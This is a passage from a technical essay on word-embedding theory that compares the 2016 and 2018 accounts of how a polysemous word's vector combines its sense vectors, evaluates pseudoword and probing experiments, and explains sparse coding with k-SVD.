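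- A word's vector is a linear function of its row of PMI values, and the merger leaves all the other words' vectors alone. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, pointed out that the linear part holds exactly if a least-squares fit produces the vectors. For word2vec it holds only approximately.

The invented counts from the first section can be used to check this approximation. "Shirt" and "referee" are in 1,000 pairs each, so r = 1. The base-2 PMI of "shirt" with "collar" is 4, and so is that of "referee" with "goal". Merging the two words gives 34 pairs with "collar", where 4 would be expected by chance. The new PMI is 3.09, close to the approximate value of 4 − 1 = 3, and "goal" gets the same value by symmetry. The entries for "knot" and "the" stay at 0. The merged row is therefore 0.77 times the row for "shirt" plus 0.77 times the row for "referee". Theorem 2 would give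 both a weight of 0.5.

### One word under both rules

Arora and colleagues did not make the following comparison. Suppose "tie" occurs 900 times in its clothing sense and 100 times in its match sense. Theorem 2 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For the constants in the 2016 rule, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* gives estimates from artificial words of α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 1 − 0.5 log10 r. With r = 9, the weights are about 1 and 0.52. The cosines in the table assume that the two sense vectors have the same length and are at right angles.

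| | Weight of clothing | Weight of match | Cosine with clothing | Cosine with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 (2018) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Fitted rule (2016) | 1 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Under Theorem 2, the match sense is barely distinguishable from the roughly 0.06 typical of random directions, but under the 2016 rule an algorithm should find it fairly easily. Rare senses should therefore be easier to recover from finished vectors if the 2016 rule is closer to the truth.

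The rules give different weights because one averages contexts and the other fits logarithms. Suppose a neighbouring word occurs near the match sense of "tie" 100 times as often as chance predicts. Only a tenth of the occurrences of "tie" have that sense, so the neighbouring word occurs near "tie" as a whole about 10 times as often as chance predicts. The ratio falls to a tenth of its value, but its base-10 logarithm falls only by half, from 2 to 1. Averages of contexts follow the change in the ratio, while vectors whose dot products fit PMI follow the change in its logarithm.

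How much the logarithm helps therefore depends on how strong the associations are. The next table shows the same calculation for neighbours with different association strengths, but without the first of the three simplifications. Each neighbour now occurs near the clothing sense as often as chance predicts.

| Times chance, near the match sense | Times chance, near "tie" | Fraction of the excess over chance that remains | Fraction of the PMI that remains |
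|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The third column is always 0.1, the weight from Theorem 2. The fourth starts near 0.1, because the logarithm of 1 + x is nearly x when x is small, and then rises. So the two derivations agree when associations are weak and diverge as they get stronger. You would expect the fitted value of 0.52 if a typical neighbour of a sense occurred with it 100 times as often as chance. The same assumption gives a weight of 0.15 at r = 100, where the fitted formula gives 0 and Ma's slides give a value above 0.1. That agreement is encouraging, but choosing one number to match a curve isn't strong evidence, and real words have neighbours whose associations vary widely in strength.

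The 2018 version still mentions the logarithm. Arora and colleagues say that when they estimate how often each sense is used, they ignore "low-order terms involving the logarithm" in Theorem 2. The theorem as printed contains no logarithm, so the remark may be left over from an earlier draft.

### An ambiguous word breaks the model

Theorem 2 has a weak point that its short proof hides. It applies Theorem 1 to the two senses and also to the ambiguous word, and Theorem 1 assumes that a word's probability is a single exponential, exp(c · v_w) / Z_c. If each sense of "tie" follows that rule, then the word as a whole has the probability

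P(tie | c) = [exp(c · v_tie1) + exp(c · v_tie2)] / Z_c

A sum of two different exponentials is not itself an exponential, so no vector v_tie makes the model true for "tie".

Suppose the sense vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), ignoring Z_c, which is nearly the same everywhere. In text about clothing, where c is (1, 0), the sum is 54.6 + 1 = 55.6, and in text about football it is the same. Halfway between the two topics it falls to 33.8. A single vector (a, a), equally close to both senses, can't reproduce the two peaks that an ambiguous word needs. For any positive a, it gives exp(a) at the two topics and exp(1.41a) halfway between them, so its only peak is at the halfway point, and the word is most likely in text about clothing and football at once. This is another form of the problem of AND and OR from the first section.

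Theorem 2 is correct if v_tie means "the vector that gives the right average estimate of the topic c". If you see the word "tie" and don't know which sense it has, your average estimate of c is the average of the estimates for the two senses, weighted by their shares. But skip-gram and GloVe train vectors so that their dot products approximate logarithms of co-occurrence, which can give an ambiguous word a different vector.

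The vectors' lengths give another reason for doubt. In both versions of the model, more frequent words have longer vectors. "Tie" is more frequent than either of its senses, so its vector should be longer than both sense vectors. But a weighted average, whose weights add up to 1, can't be longer than the longer sense vector. Weights of 1 and 0.52 at least allow a longer sum. If the sense vectors are equal in length and at right angles, the sum is 13 percent longer than either.

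The good fit of Theorem 1 on real words, many of which are ambiguous, doesn't show that the shares are right. The cosine between A u_w and v_w is about 0.95, but the two predictions for "tie" in the table above have a cosine of 0.93 with each other, so a fit of that quality can't distinguish between them. Cosines also ignore vector length.

### Word vectors do not spread evenly

Several researchers have criticised the assumption that word vectors spread evenly. Arora and colleagues had tested it on vectors for 68,430 words from Wikipedia. Z_c was within 10 percent of its average for most of the 1,000 random directions they tried for c. Its values were also concentrated for GloVe and CBOW vectors.

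Mu and Viswanath (2017) got very different results in *All-but-the-Top*. If vectors are spread evenly around zero, their average should be close to zero, but in every set they examined, the average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. For the random-walk vectors, the average had length 0.70 and the typical length was 2.27. After they subtracted the average, about ten of the 300 dimensions still had far more than their share of the variation, and the top two largely reflected word frequency. They then computed Z_c along the main directions of variation. The ratio of the smallest value to the largest, which would be 1 if Z_c were constant, was 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, so for GloVe Z_c was about 15 times as large in one direction as in another.

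Both sets of measurements can be right. A random direction in 300 dimensions is almost at right angles to any ten particular ones, so a test with random directions mostly misses the dominant directions, where Z_c varies. The length of c matters too. Arora and colleagues adjusted it to the average length of the word vectors, whereas Mu and Viswanath always used a length of 1, which makes the exponents much larger for GloVe's long vectors than for word2vec's. The theory needs a constant Z_c only for almost all directions. But the topics of real text are not random directions, and if many of them lie along the dominant ones, Z_c can meet this condition and still vary across those topics.

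Mu and Viswanath also proposed subtracting the average vector and removing the top two or three directions. This raised the ratios to 0.95 for word2vec and 0.6 for GloVe, and the resulting vectors did slightly better on most word-similarity tests. They showed that the link between the random-walk model and PMI still holds if vectors are spread evenly around some point other than zero. The 2018 model doesn't include these steps. It allows topics to be spread unevenly, but its approximation Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²) depends only on the length of c, so the word vectors must still be spread evenly.

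For skip-gram, the uneven spread comes partly from the training procedure. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found that its word vectors all lie in a narrow cone, and that the separate vectors it learns for words as neighbours point almost the opposite way. The effect grew stronger as the program drew more random words for each real pair. They varied this number from 1 to 15, and the ten trials at each setting gave practically identical results. GloVe vectors showed nothing similar. The cone seems to have little to do with meaning, because subtracting the average vector hardly changed the correlation with human ratings of word similarity, which fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

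A large shared component affects the weighted sum in two ways that these papers don't discuss. If every vector contains the same component μ, the vector for "tie" contains it once. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1 and so reproduce μ, but weights of 1 and 0.52 give 1.52μ. The 2016 rule therefore makes better sense for vectors with the average removed. The shared component also makes all vectors more similar. In the skip-gram vectors that Mu and Viswanath trained, the average vector had a length of 1.25 and a typical vector had a length of 2.32, which implies a cosine of about 0.29 between two random words. A random word then has a cosine of about 0.36 with the plane of two others, compared with 0.08 for evenly spread vectors. This makes it less impressive to find a word near the plane of its senses, though a cosine above 0.9 would still be far beyond chance.

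Another objection, from Allen and Hospedales, is that the random-walk model gives each word one vector, whereas word2vec learns two. If a single set of vectors reproduced PMI exactly, the PMI of a word with itself would be the squared length of its vector, which can't be negative. More generally, the PMI table would have to be positive semi-definite, which means that the squared lengths it implies for words and all their weighted sums are never negative. PMI tables from typical corpora aren't positive semi-definite, as Ma also noted in his slides. The model's fit to PMI is only approximate, so this is a reason to expect errors but doesn't refute the model.

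Their own theory doesn't assume the even spread or the random walk. They proved that the vector for "king" is close to the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal" if "king" occurs in the same contexts as "man" and "royal" together, and gave exact formulas for the error. This explains the AND kind of addition but not ambiguous words, because people don't write "tie" when clothing and football come up together. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) similarly criticizes earlier theories for relying on strong assumptions about the vectors or word frequencies.

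All this weakens the 2018 derivation more than the 2016 one. Theorem 1, on which the 2018 derivation rests, needs the approximation for Z_c at every step. The 2016 derivation merges two rows of a PMI table, which is only arithmetic. To extend the result to vectors, it needs only a training method that fits PMI in a roughly linear way, for whatever reason.

### Newer theories of word2vec

Recent work has made that last condition easier to examine. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation that behaves very similarly in practice. This let them calculate the final vectors directly from the corpus statistics and the training settings, without assuming a model of how the text was generated. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry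 in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which builds on this kind of result, the vectors come from the top eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*. These eigenvectors are the matrix's main patterns, and vectors with more dimensions can include finer ones.

In such a solution, each word's vector is a linear function of its row in M*. So the third simplification behind the 2016 rule holds, as long as merging two words out of tens of thousands barely changes the main patterns. This does not require an even spread, and the theory gives no reason to expect one, since the broad patterns have more weight than the fine ones.

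But M* is not quite PMI. If R is how many times as often as chance two words occur together, the entry in M* is 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), while PMI is log R. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes M* as a very close approximation to PMI, because with natural logarithms

PMI = M* + M*³/12 + M*⁵/80 + …

That is true when R is near 1 but not for strong associations, because M* can never exceed 2. At R = 100, M* is 1.96, while PMI is 4.61. If we apply the formula to the "tie" example, which extrapolates beyond these papers, the entry for a strong neighbour of the match sense falls from 1.96 to 1.66 when the senses merge. It keeps 85 percent of its value, compared with 52 percent for PMI and 10 percent for the raw excess over chance. If real word2vec vectors followed M* as closely as this calculation assumes, rare senses would be even more prominent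 than the 2016 rule predicts.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a separate reason to prefer logarithms to raw ratios. In its model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female, and each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI table has one main pattern per attribute, while the table of ratios has extra ones for combinations of attributes. The model gives every word a single list of attributes, and the paper mentions words with several senses, such as "bank", as a complication.

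## Testing the sum on artificial and real ambiguous words

Checking the weighted sum directly requires the sense vectors of an ambiguous word. For a real word, obtaining them means labelling a very large corpus by sense. Experimenters can avoid this labelling by creating a pseudoword, for example by merging "banana" and "lawsuit" into one token, and using the original vectors for the two words as its sense vectors.

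### Merging two random words

For the 2016 preprint of *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia, then picked two words at random and merged them into a pseudoword. They deleted the two words' vectors and trained one for the pseudoword, keeping all other vectors fixed. They repeated this with pairs of many different frequency ratios r. The new vector's cosine with the plane through the two original vectors averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a random vector, it would be about 0.08.

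For 100 pseudowords, they also found the weights that brought the sum closest to the trained vector. The common word's weight, α, stayed near 1. The rare word's weight followed β ≈ 1 − c log10 r, where r is the ratio of the common word's frequency to the rare word's and c is about 0.5. With c = 0.5, β is about 0.85 when r is 2, 0.5 when r is 10 and 0.15 when r is 50. The formula would give negative weights for r above 100.

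Fitting two weights is much easier than predicting them. The cosine with the plane is the best that any pair of weights could achieve, including negative ones. A trained vector equal to v1 − 0.5 v2 would have a cosine of 1 with the plane but would still contradict the Linearity Assertion. The fitted weights rule that out here, but they come from the same trained vectors they describe.

The constant c also came from the data. In the derivation, c is roughly a word's average PMI with its neighbours divided by the average of the squared PMI. If all the neighbours had the same PMI p, c would be 1/p, so a value of 0.5 would correspond to a base-10 PMI of 2. Words differ in how strong their associations are, which would explain why the measured values of β were spread around the curve. But Arora and colleagues derived only that c should be of moderate size. A stricter test would calculate c for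 each pair from the PMI table before training the pseudoword.

Keeping the other vectors fixed also makes the test more favorable to the theory, because one of the simplifying assumptions behind the 2016 rule is that a merger doesn't change them. In ordinary training, every vector can change.

### Setting the weights in advance

The 2018 version of the test had no parameters to fit. Arora and colleagues picked m pairs of words, with no word in more than one pair, and merged each pair into a pseudoword. They then trained vectors for the pseudowords while keeping the vectors of the unmerged words fixed. The predicted vector for each pseudoword was the average of its two words' original vectors, weighted by each word's share of the pair's occurrences, as in Theorem 2.

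They used GloVe and their own method, SN ("squared norm"), which comes from their earlier paper on the random-walk model. SN fits vectors so that ‖v_x + v_y‖², plus a constant, matches the logarithm of how often x and y occur together, following the model's equation for joint probability.

The table gives the average cosine between the trained and predicted vectors, and the average relative error. The relative error is the squared distance between the two vectors divided by the squared length of the predicted one. The rows marked "equal lengths" show what the relative error would be if every trained vector were as long as predicted, which is 2 − 2 × cosine. These rows are not from the paper.

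| | 10 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, cosine | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GloVe, relative error | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| GloVe, error with equal lengths | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| SN, cosine | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SN, relative error | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SN, error with equal lengths | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

All the cosines are far above chance. With 30,000 pairs, 60,000 words, or about 90 percent of the vocabulary, are merged into pseudowords. Most neighbours of a pseudoword are then pseudowords themselves, and the original vectors represent its senses poorly, so GloVe's drop to 0.77 is unsurprising. SN's drop at 1,000 pairs is harder to explain, because those pairs use only about 3 percent of the vocabulary and SN follows the theory more directly than the other methods do.

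A pair of words hardly tests the sum if one word is much more frequent than the other. Assuming the sense vectors are equally long and at right angles, the vector of a word nine times as frequent as its partner has a cosine of 0.99 with the weighted average, so ignoring the rare word would work almost as well as including it. Pairs of similar frequency are more informative because either word's vector alone would have a cosine of only about 0.71.

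### What the cosine hides

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and the relative error in every column of the table is larger than it would be if the predicted lengths were right. For GloVe with ten pairs, a pseudoword with the average cosine of 0.91 and the average error of 0.29 would have a trained vector either 25 percent longer or 43 percent shorter than predicted. Longer is more plausible, because a pseudoword is more frequent than either of its parts and frequent words tend to have longer vectors.

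The 2016 weights would also make the vectors longer. The next table compares the two rules, again for sense vectors of equal length at right angles. The last column shows the relative error you would get by testing Theorem 2 on vectors that followed the 2016 rule.

| r | Theorem 2 weights | 2016 weights | Cosine between the two sums | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
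| 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1, 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.97, 0.03 | 1, 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The cosine between the two sums never falls below about 0.93, whatever the frequency ratio. So GloVe's cosine of 0.91 is good evidence that the pseudoword's vector is close to some positive combination of the two originals, but it doesn't show which rule is right. When the two words are equally frequent, the rules give the same direction and differ by a factor of two in length. The relative error could distinguish them, but only if the results were broken down by frequency ratio, and the published figures are averages over all pairs.

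Arora and colleagues also trained all the vectors from scratch with word2vec. Vectors from separate training runs aren't directly comparable, so they used the unmerged words to learn a linear map from the new space to the old one and applied it to the pseudowords. The cosines were between 0.86 and 0.92 and the relative errors between 0.20 and 0.32. This is the most convincing of the pseudoword results because the other vectors weren't held fixed during training.

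An independent experiment shows how much cosine similarity can fail to capture. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) trained 100-dimensional CBOW vectors on 482 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced each of eight words, including "bridges" and "jobs", with seven pseudowords of equal frequency. One pseudoword occurred only where the original word had been, and one occurred only at random places in the corpus. The other five mixed the two kinds of place in evenly spaced proportions, which in effect gave the word a second, meaningless sense.

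The vectors got shorter roughly in proportion to the share of random occurrences, while their direction changed only moderately. Only the purely random pseudoword had a vector roughly at right angles to the original. A weighted sum would behave like this if the vector for pure noise were short. For example, if the noise vector is a tenth as long as the word's own vector and half the occurrences are random, with weights of 0.5 each, the sum is about half as long as the original vector, but its cosine with the original is still 0.995.

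The steady shrinking fits Theorem 2 better than the 2016 rule, which gives a word that makes up half the occurrences a weight of about 1 and so would leave the vector hardly any shorter. But frequency could also explain the shrinking, because the number of genuine occurrences falls as the noise increases, and Wilson and Schakel found in a separate experiment that rarer words have shorter vectors even when their contexts stay the same. They also found that a vector's direction changes with frequency alone, which would lower the cosines in any pseudoword test, since the merged word is always more frequent than its parts. As a next step, they suggested mixing the contexts of two real words in varying proportions. The first version of the preprint by Arora and colleagues appeared a month later.

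### Predicting a word from its contexts

Arora and colleagues also separately tested Theorem 1, that one linear map turns any word's average context into its vector. They started with GloVe vectors and paragraphs sampled from Wikipedia. For each occurrence of a word, they computed the SIF embedding of the 20-word window around it by averaging the window's word vectors, with less weight on frequent words. They averaged these embeddings for each word, fitted the map by regression on two thirds of the words, and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third.

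Over these held-out words, the cosine between predicted and real vectors averaged 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.58 without the map. This average rose only slightly as the sample grew from 250,000 paragraphs to a million. Word2vec and SN vectors gave similar results. The results on held-out words show that the regression hadn't just memorised its examples, even though the map has 90,000 adjustable numbers for 300-dimensional vectors.

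A bigger concern is that each window may have included the word whose vector the map has to predict. In the theorem, a window includes the word at its centre. If the test's windows did too, each average already contained a small share of that word's vector. Averaging over many occurrences evens out the differences between neighbours but leaves that share intact, and a linear map can amplify it. The map might score below 0.96 if the averages included only the neighbours.

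This test also provides little evidence about ambiguity. The derivation of the weighted sum assumes that the map works equally well for the whole word and for each sense separately, but the regression used only whole words.

### Sense vectors from dictionary text

For real ambiguous words, Arora and colleagues used WordNet in place of a labelled corpus. WordNet gives a definition and example sentences for each sense of a word, which they turned into one vector per sense. If the Linearity Assertion holds, the word's ordinary vector should lie close to the span of these sense vectors. The average cosine between the word vectors and these spans was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method.

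The cosine similarity between a random vector and the span of k random vectors in d dimensions is about √(k/d). With three senses and 300 dimensions, this chance level is √(3/300) = 0.1. It rises slowly with the number of senses, reaching 0.13 at 4.77 senses, the average for ambiguous words in WordNet.

Vectors from real text share common components, which makes them more alike than random vectors, so the theoretical chance level of 0.1 is too low a baseline for the result of 0.72. *Geometry of Polysemy* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016) provides a more realistic one. It represented each of 14,829 random Wikipedia passages by the three main directions of variation among its word vectors, then compared the vector for "typhoon" with each of these three-dimensional spaces. The average cosine was 0.305, about three times the chance level. This isn't an exact match for the WordNet test, because the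 three directions come from one passage rather than three separate texts.

For the 14,829 passages that did contain "typhoon", the average was 0.693. "Typhoon" has only one sense, so no sum of senses was involved, yet a single ordinary passage came nearly as close to the word's vector as the WordNet text did for ambiguous words. The passages apparently included the word itself, which makes a high score easier to reach.

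The WordNet test may have the same flaw. Example sentences normally contain the word they illustrate, and Arora and colleagues don't say that they removed it. Leaving it in could matter a good deal. For example, three texts of 20 words each might share only the target word, which occurs once in each. If all the word vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the sum of the three texts contains the target vector three times and 57 unrelated vectors once each. Its cosine with the target is then 3/√(9 + 57), or 0.37, purely because the texts contain the target word and regardless of its senses.

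The WordNet result therefore shows that a word's vector is related to text about its senses, which is unsurprising. The result would be stronger evidence for the sum if the cosine were noticeably lower when one sense was missing from the span, or much lower for the span of a single sense.

### Related and unrelated senses

Random pairs of words imitate homonyms like "bank", but most ambiguous words have related senses. Related senses share some of their neighbours, although the 2016 derivation explicitly assumes that senses share none. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, words with related senses should be closer to their individual senses than homonyms are. For two equally common senses with vectors of the same length, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each if the vectors are at right angles, and 0.87 if they have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Words with a single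 sense should be closest of all to their sense vectors.

Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson (2021), in *Probing Lexical Ambiguity*, compared the word2vec vectors of 964 words with one sense, 4,096 with related senses and 335 homonyms. For each word, they averaged the vectors of the words in each of its dictionary definitions, then measured the average cosine between these definition vectors and the word's own vector. They also adjusted for word frequency, length and similar properties. Single-sense words were closest to their definitions, followed by words with related senses and then homonyms, and all the differences were statistically significant.

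The homonyms also had more senses, 8.0 on average compared with 4.4 for the words with related senses, but Beekhuizen and colleagues found that relatedness still made a difference after they accounted for the number of senses. When they used Wikipedia passages instead of definitions, the order was the same, but with film and television subtitles, only the homonyms stood out. GloVe and two other kinds of vectors gave inconsistent results, and the GloVe vectors were much more sensitive to word frequency.

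These results fit a weighted sum, but they would also fit many other ways of combining senses. Any vector that lies between a word's senses will be further from each of them when the senses are further apart.

### Which weights fit real words

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, came much closer to the original thought experiment. They used Wikipedia links as sense labels. An occurrence of "apple" belongs to the class "food" if it links to the page on the fruit, and to "organization" if it links to the company. With 34 such classes and a corpus of 550 million words, they trained ordinary vectors for the linked words and separate vectors for their senses, such as "apple" as food and "apple" as an organization.

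Then they built two artificial vectors for every ambiguous word. One was the sum of its sense vectors with equal weights, and the other was the sum with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences, as in Theorem 2. For each kind of vector, they trained classifiers to detect which classes a word belongs to and tested them on 44,250 other words, half of them ambiguous. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, for vectors of 300 numbers and a small neural network classifier.

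| | Weighted by frequency | Ordinary word vector | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.832 |
| Skip-gram with word order | 0.767 | 0.797 | 0.842 |

The ordinary vectors fell between the two sums in both rows. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded that an ordinary vector weights its senses somewhere between equally and by frequency. The 2016 rule's weights also fall in that range. At r = 9, the rule gives the rare sense about half the weight of the common sense, while Theorem 2 gives it a ninth.

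This evidence is indirect, because Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared classification scores and didn't measure how close the ordinary vectors were to either sum. The equal-weight sums may also have an unfair advantage. A classifier could tell whether a word was ambiguous with 97 percent accuracy from an equal-weight sum, compared with 81 percent from either an ordinary vector or a frequency-weighted sum. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues attribute this to rare senses being easier to detect. But skip-gram vectors have a large component in common, and adding two of them doubles that component while the distinctive parts grow less. The classifier could use this to detect that a vector is a sum, even though they scaled the vectors to equal length for this test. The gap between ordinary and frequency-weighted vectors is less affected by this problem, and that gap is the one that counts against Theorem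 2.

Ordinary vectors still represented rare senses badly. The classifiers' detection rate dropped sharply for senses that made up less than 30 percent of a word's occurrences. For frequency-weighted sums, the drop began at 40 percent. So the logarithm seems to help rare senses, but much less than Ma's "Rare meaning is not swamped" suggests. This may not matter much in practice, since the frequency-weighted sums did best at classifying names in context and the equal-weight sums did worst. One equal-weight error was classifying "Friday" as a location, because there is a Friday Mountain.

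On balance, the measurements suggest that the weights give rare senses more than their share. The 2016 experiment found such weights directly, and the lengths in the 2018 experiment probably support them, as do the classifiers trained on labelled text. The main evidence against them is the shrinking vectors in the noise experiment, which have another explanation. Arora and colleagues did not compare the two sets of weights in their 2018 paper, even though their earlier curve disagrees with their new theorem. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* still used the theorem's weights in 2025. One could check which set is right fairly easily by using the labelled Wikipedia corpus to fit the weights for every word with two senses and plotting them against r.

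## Recovering senses by sparse coding

The pseudoword tests compared a weighted sum of two known vectors with the pseudoword's trained vector. For a real ambiguous word, only the sum is known, and it can be split in infinitely many ways. For example, (0.8, 0.6) equals 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1), but it also equals (0.5, 0.5) + (0.3, 0.1). So even if the Linearity Assertion is exactly right, you can't work out the senses of "tie" from its vector alone.

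### Sharing directions across the vocabulary

Arora and colleagues got round this in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* by splitting all the word vectors at once. The clothing sense of "tie" should have much the same neighbours as the clothing sense of "bow", and both should have vectors close to those of "shirt" and "jacket", so one direction can stand in for all of them. If a fairly small set of such directions can build every word vector, using only a few for each word, then most ways of splitting "tie" are ruled out because their parts aren't useful for any other word.

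The random-walk model gives a reason to expect such directions. Its topics are directions too, and the one for clothing has to lie near the clothing words. There is a seeming circularity here, which Arora and colleagues pointed out. A sense is worth recording if it belongs to an important topic, but a topic is important only if it accounts for a noticeable share of the words. Their answer was to solve for both at once. They looked for directions A_1 to A_m, the discourse atoms, and weights α such that for every word w

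v_w = Σ_j α_{w,j} A_j + η_w

where at most k of a word's weights differ from zero and η_w is an error. The best solution is the one with the smallest total squared error:

minimise Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_{w,j} A_j‖²

This is sparse coding. The set of atoms is the dictionary, and it is overcomplete if m is greater than the number of dimensions.

Sparse coding has to reproduce the word vectors from far fewer numbers than they contain, so a good fit is far from guaranteed. About 60,000 words with 300 numbers each make 18 million numbers. A dictionary of 2,000 atoms has 600,000 numbers, and five weights per word add another 300,000, plus a list of which atoms each word uses. Each atom is used for 150 words on average.

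### How k-SVD works

Even if the 2,000 atoms were known, there would be about 265 trillion ways to choose five of them for a single word, far too many to try. Aharon, Elad and colleagues, in *K-SVD*, noted that finding the sparsest representation exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their k-SVD algorithm finds an approximate solution by alternating between two easier problems. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, describe how it works on word vectors. Arora and colleagues used randomly picked word vectors as the first atoms.

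1. **Choose atoms for each word.** The atoms stay fixed, and a procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit finds the one closest in direction to the word's vector. It subtracts as much of that atom as fits and finds the atom closest to what is left, the residual. Then it recalculates both weights so that the two atoms together fit the original vector as well as possible. It goes on like this until the word has k atoms.
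2. **Update each atom.** To update the clothing atom, the program takes only the words that currently use it and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms. What remains is the part that the clothing atom has to explain. The program replaces the atom with the direction that fits these remainders best, and resets its weight in each word. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition (SVD), gives both the direction and the weights.

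Suppose two words use the atom (1, 0), and their remainders are (2, 1) and (4, 2). The best weights for that atom are 2 and 4, which leave a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. The update changes the atom to (0.89, 0.45) and the weights to 2.24 and 4.47, and the error drops to zero. No word gains an atom in this step, so each word still uses at most k atoms. The program then returns to the first step, since a different set of atoms may now fit a word better. Arseniev-Koehler's group stopped after ten rounds.

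k-SVD is named after k-means, a common clustering algorithm. As Aharon and colleagues explained, clustering is the extreme case of sparse coding in which each item uses a single atom with a weight of 1. So k-SVD in effect clusters the whole vocabulary, and each word can belong to several clusters. Unlike the multi-prototype methods, it needs only the finished vectors, not the training text.

### Three atoms in a plane

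A small example with three atoms in two dimensions shows what sparsity can and can't determine. The atoms are clothing at (1, 0), football at (0, 1) and sportswear, which is related to both, at (0.6, 0.8).

If the word "jersey" has the vector (1.2, 1.6), it is exactly twice the sportswear atom. It also equals 1.2 times the clothing atom plus 1.6 times the football atom, but that uses two atoms. The sparsest code therefore uses only the sportswear atom, and it is unique because no two atoms lie on the same line through the origin.

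Now suppose that "tie" really is 1.2 clothing plus 0.8 football, which gives the vector (1.2, 0.8). Each pair of atoms can reproduce it exactly:

| Atoms used | Clothing | Football | Sportswear |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothing and football | 1.2 | 0.8 | – |
| clothing and sportswear | 0.6 | – | 1 |
| football and sportswear | – | −0.8 | 2 |

Banning negative weights removes only the last row. Matching pursuit picks sportswear first because its dot product with "tie" is 1.36, compared with 1.2 for clothing and 0.8 for the drawn match. The residual is (0.384, −0.288), which is closest to clothing. The algorithm ends with 0.6 clothing plus 1 sportswear, which fits "tie" exactly but gives the drawn match no weight.

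This kind of exact ambiguity is much rarer in 300 dimensions. A group of atoms is linearly dependent if one of them is a weighted sum of the others, as is always the case for three vectors in a plane. According to *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004), every sum of k atoms is unique if and only if the smallest linearly dependent group has more than 2k members. Exact sums of five atoms therefore require the smallest dependent group to have more than 10 members. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions it has 301, so these sums would be unique.

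Word vectors are only approximately sums of atoms, so several sets of five atoms may fit a given vector almost equally well. Even when only one set is right, matching pursuit can miss it because it never drops an atom it has already selected.

### Five atoms per word and 2,000 in all

Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors trained with their own SN method on three billion words of Wikipedia. They chose k = 5 by experiment and described it as the maximum number of senses a word may have. A higher limit reduces the error, but some of the extra weights are bound to be too small to distinguish from noise. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues also found that the words around each atom became less alike as the number of atoms per word increased.

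The size of the dictionary was harder to settle, so Arora's group ran k-SVD several times from different random starting points. An atom that reflects something in the language should turn up in every run. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close match in another, and merging the runs and removing duplicates left a dictionary of about the same size. The group took this as a sign that there are about 2,000 significant topics.

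The appendix to the July 2016 revision covers five runs with 2,000 atoms each. About two thirds of the atoms in one run had a cosine above 0.85 with an atom from another, and two atoms this similar usually have the same ten nearest words. This agreement is far above chance, since even the closest pair among 2,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.28. The other third of the atoms depended on the program's starting point.

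The size of the merged dictionary is harder to explain. If a third of the atoms have no match, merging two runs should give about 2,700 atoms, and merging five should give more than 4,000, but the merged dictionary had 2,376. Arora and colleagues say that they also removed unstable atoms, which they defined as those with no atom in the other runs at a similarity above 0.2. That can hardly explain the gap, because the other runs contain 8,000 atoms, and even a random direction would pass this test more than 80 percent of the time. Presumably they merged or removed atoms more freely than the appendix suggests. The appendix also gives no overlap for dictionaries of other sizes, so the evidence shows that most of the atoms are stable, but not that 2,000 atoms is a better size than 1,500 or 3,000.

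Some of the atoms were meaningless, and Arora's group discarded around 100 because they appeared in the sums for a very large number of words or had no words close to them. In the July revision they were stricter and cut the merged dictionary from 2,376 atoms to 2,095. They dropped the 25 most used atoms as signs of a bias in the vectors or the corpus. These may well be the dominant directions that Mu and Viswanath found in every set of word vectors. Other discarded atoms lay near the usernames of Wikipedia editors or the surnames of people called Albert.

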